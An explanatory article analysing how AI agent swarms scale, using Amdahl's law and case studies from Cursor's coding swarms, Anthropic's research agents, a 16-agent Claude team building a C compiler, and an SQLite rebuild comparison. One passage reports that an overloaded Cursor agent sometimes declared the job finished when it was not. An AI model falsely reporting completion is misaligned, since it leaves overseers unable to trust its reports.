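This formula is Amdahl's law. If s is 20%, the sequential part still takes 20% of the original time, while ten workers cut the rest from 80% to 8%. The job takes 28% as long, so it runs 3.6 times as fast. With 100 workers, it takes 20.8% as long and runs 4.8 times as fast. No number of workers can make it more than five times as fast.

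In practice, each added worker also needs instructions and produces results that have to be combined. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that this extra work adds 0.2% of the original time per worker.

| Workers | Speed-up without overhead | Speed-up with overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 300 | 4.9 | 1.2 |

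With even this small overhead, the curve peaks at 20 workers and then falls instead of leveling off. The two columns are so close up to ten workers that someone testing only small teams could easily miss the later decline.

By the simple formula, a 4.5-fold speed-up is possible only if no more than 22% of the work is sequential. If the K2.5 swarm reached that speed-up with all 100 subagents, using 300 would raise it only to about 4.6. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* gives the same range of 3 to 4.5 for the 300-agent version, but that figure is probably repeated from the K2.5 measurement. A larger swarm could still save more time on a larger job if the sequential part doesn't grow with the job.

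Anthropic reports a larger time saving, of up to 90% for complex questions, but its baseline was a team that ran subagents and tool calls one at a time, not a single agent. The saving came from running three to five subagents in parallel and letting each make three or more tool calls at once. The lead agent still has to wait for the slowest subagent in each stage.

### Twenty coding agents and one lock

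Anthropic wrote in June 2025 that most coding was less suitable than research for teams of agents, because fewer parts of it can be done in parallel. Fortune reported in January 2026 that Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, had experimented with hundreds of agents on a single project. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor moved from agents of equal status to a hierarchy.

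At first, the agents coordinated through a shared file. Each agent locked the file, claimed a task and released the lock. But agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, and the others had to wait. Twenty agents achieved the throughput of two or three. Under Amdahl's law, this would happen if 30% to 47% of the work were sequential. If that share stayed the same, even an unlimited number of agents could do no more than the work of 2.1 to 3.4 agents.

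Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a change only if another agent had altered the file in the meantime. This was more reliable, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the whole project.

The next design separated planners, which create tasks, from workers, which carry them out. This also took several attempts, which Lin describes in *Towards self-driving codebases*. In one version, a planner set out the work, a lead agent assigned it, and a judge decided whether to continue, but every cycle had to wait for its slowest worker. When Cursor gave one agent both planning and supervision, the agent was overloaded and sometimes stopped creating workers or reported that the job was finished when it wasn't.

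In the final version of Cursor's system, a planner can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can do the same. Workers don't communicate with each other, and each sends one report to the planner that requested its task. Cursor had also used an integrator to check and merge all changes, but removed it because hundreds of workers were waiting for one agent.

Cursor also had to trade speed against correctness. When it required every saved change to be free of errors, one small mistake could halt the whole team, because many agents abandoned their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Allowing a low, steady rate of errors kept agents working on their own tasks, but Lin suggests that a final version would then need a separate round of corrections.

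The team ran for about a week and wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser. Lin says that token throughput scales linearly with this design, so twice the agents process about twice the tokens. They may not complete twice as much useful work, and Lin doesn't give results by team size. The size of the largest team is also unclear. Lin's posts mention several hundred agents at once, while a Cursor engineer told the programmer Simon Willison that the peak was about 2,000.

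### Sixteen agents without an orchestrator

Agent teams can work without a hierarchy. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini describes a team of 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents at Anthropic with no orchestrator. The agents couldn't message each other, but they could read each other's code and notes. An agent claimed a task by creating a file named after it. If two agents chose the same task, the version-control system made the second pick another.

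These agents also had equal status and used locks, but several differences may explain the contrast with Cursor's first attempt. Cursor's agents had to wait for one shared file, whereas Carlini's had a separate lock for each task. Carlini also had a large set of tests, and each failed test supplied a task, so nobody needed to plan the work. The models were also different. Cursor's failure is therefore evidence against a shared lock and unclear responsibility, rather than against flat teams in general.

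Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the team used 2 billion input tokens and cost just under $20,000. It produced a 100,000-line compiler that passed 99% of most compiler test suites and could build the Linux kernel for three types of processor. The compiler still relied on GCC, an existing compiler, for one part of starting up Linux, and the programs it compiled ran less efficiently than those GCC compiled with all optimisation off. Chris Lattner, who has created several programming languages and compilers, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*.

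The kernel shows how the value of extra agents can change within a single project. While many separate tests were failing, each agent could fix a different one. But building the kernel was one large task, and all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so the team was no faster than one agent.

Carlini solved this by using GCC to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler for the rest. If the kernel didn't work, the fault was in the files the new compiler had compiled, and further trials could narrow it down. The same 16 agents could then look for different bugs. A speed-up measured at one stage, whether on the tests or during the stall on the kernel, would not have predicted the speed-up at the next.

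Carlini didn't run a single agent for comparison, but one agent doing the same sessions in sequence would have taken about 32 weeks if all the sessions had been equally useful. Running agents in parallel saved less time than this suggests, because much of the work on the kernel was duplicated. Model quality also mattered, since with the previous version, Opus 4.5, the compiler passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project.

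### Two swarms with the same models and hours

Cursor's later experiment has better controls. As Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, the company asked its old and new swarms to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. It gave the agents no internet access and didn't tell them about the tests that would grade their work. Cursor ran both swarms with the same four combinations of models and the same time limit.

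After four hours, the new swarm had passed 73% to 85% of the tests and the old one 11% to 77%. The new version did better with every combination, and all four of its runs eventually reached 100%. Cursor had changed many things at once, including how planners shared decisions, how agents resolved conflicting edits and how they reviewed each other's work. The comparison therefore supports the new design as a whole but doesn't show which change helped most.

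In the runs with Grok 4.5, a model from xAI, the number of changes was a misleading measure of progress. The old swarm saved 68,000 changes in its first two hours, about 70 times as many as the new one. But it had accumulated more than 70,000 editing conflicts by the time Cursor paused it, and 1,173 agents had worked on its most contested file. The new swarm had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and passed 80% of the tests. The number of changes could have kept rising with the number of agents while useful work stalled.

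Matching the hours did not equalize the computation. Even among the new swarm's runs, token use ranged from 2.6 billion to 14.7 billion, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. The cost ranged from $1,339, with Opus 4.8 as planner and the cheaper Composer 2.5 as workers, to $10,565, with GPT-5.5 in both roles. Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run and over 90% in most, so planning took a fairly small share. However, workers also do some of the coordination, because they have to read shared notes and deal with each other's changes.

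Lin suspects that large swarms work mainly because each agent keeps less in its context, and only secondarily because agents work in parallel. The experiment doesn't test this, since both swarms divided the context and worked in parallel. To test it, one agent could do the same planned tasks in sequence, starting each with an empty context. If it produced an equally good database more slowly, the parallel workers would have saved only time. Cursor ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 "on their own", but this seems to mean that one model filled every role, not that one agent did all the work, and Cursor graded those runs only informally.
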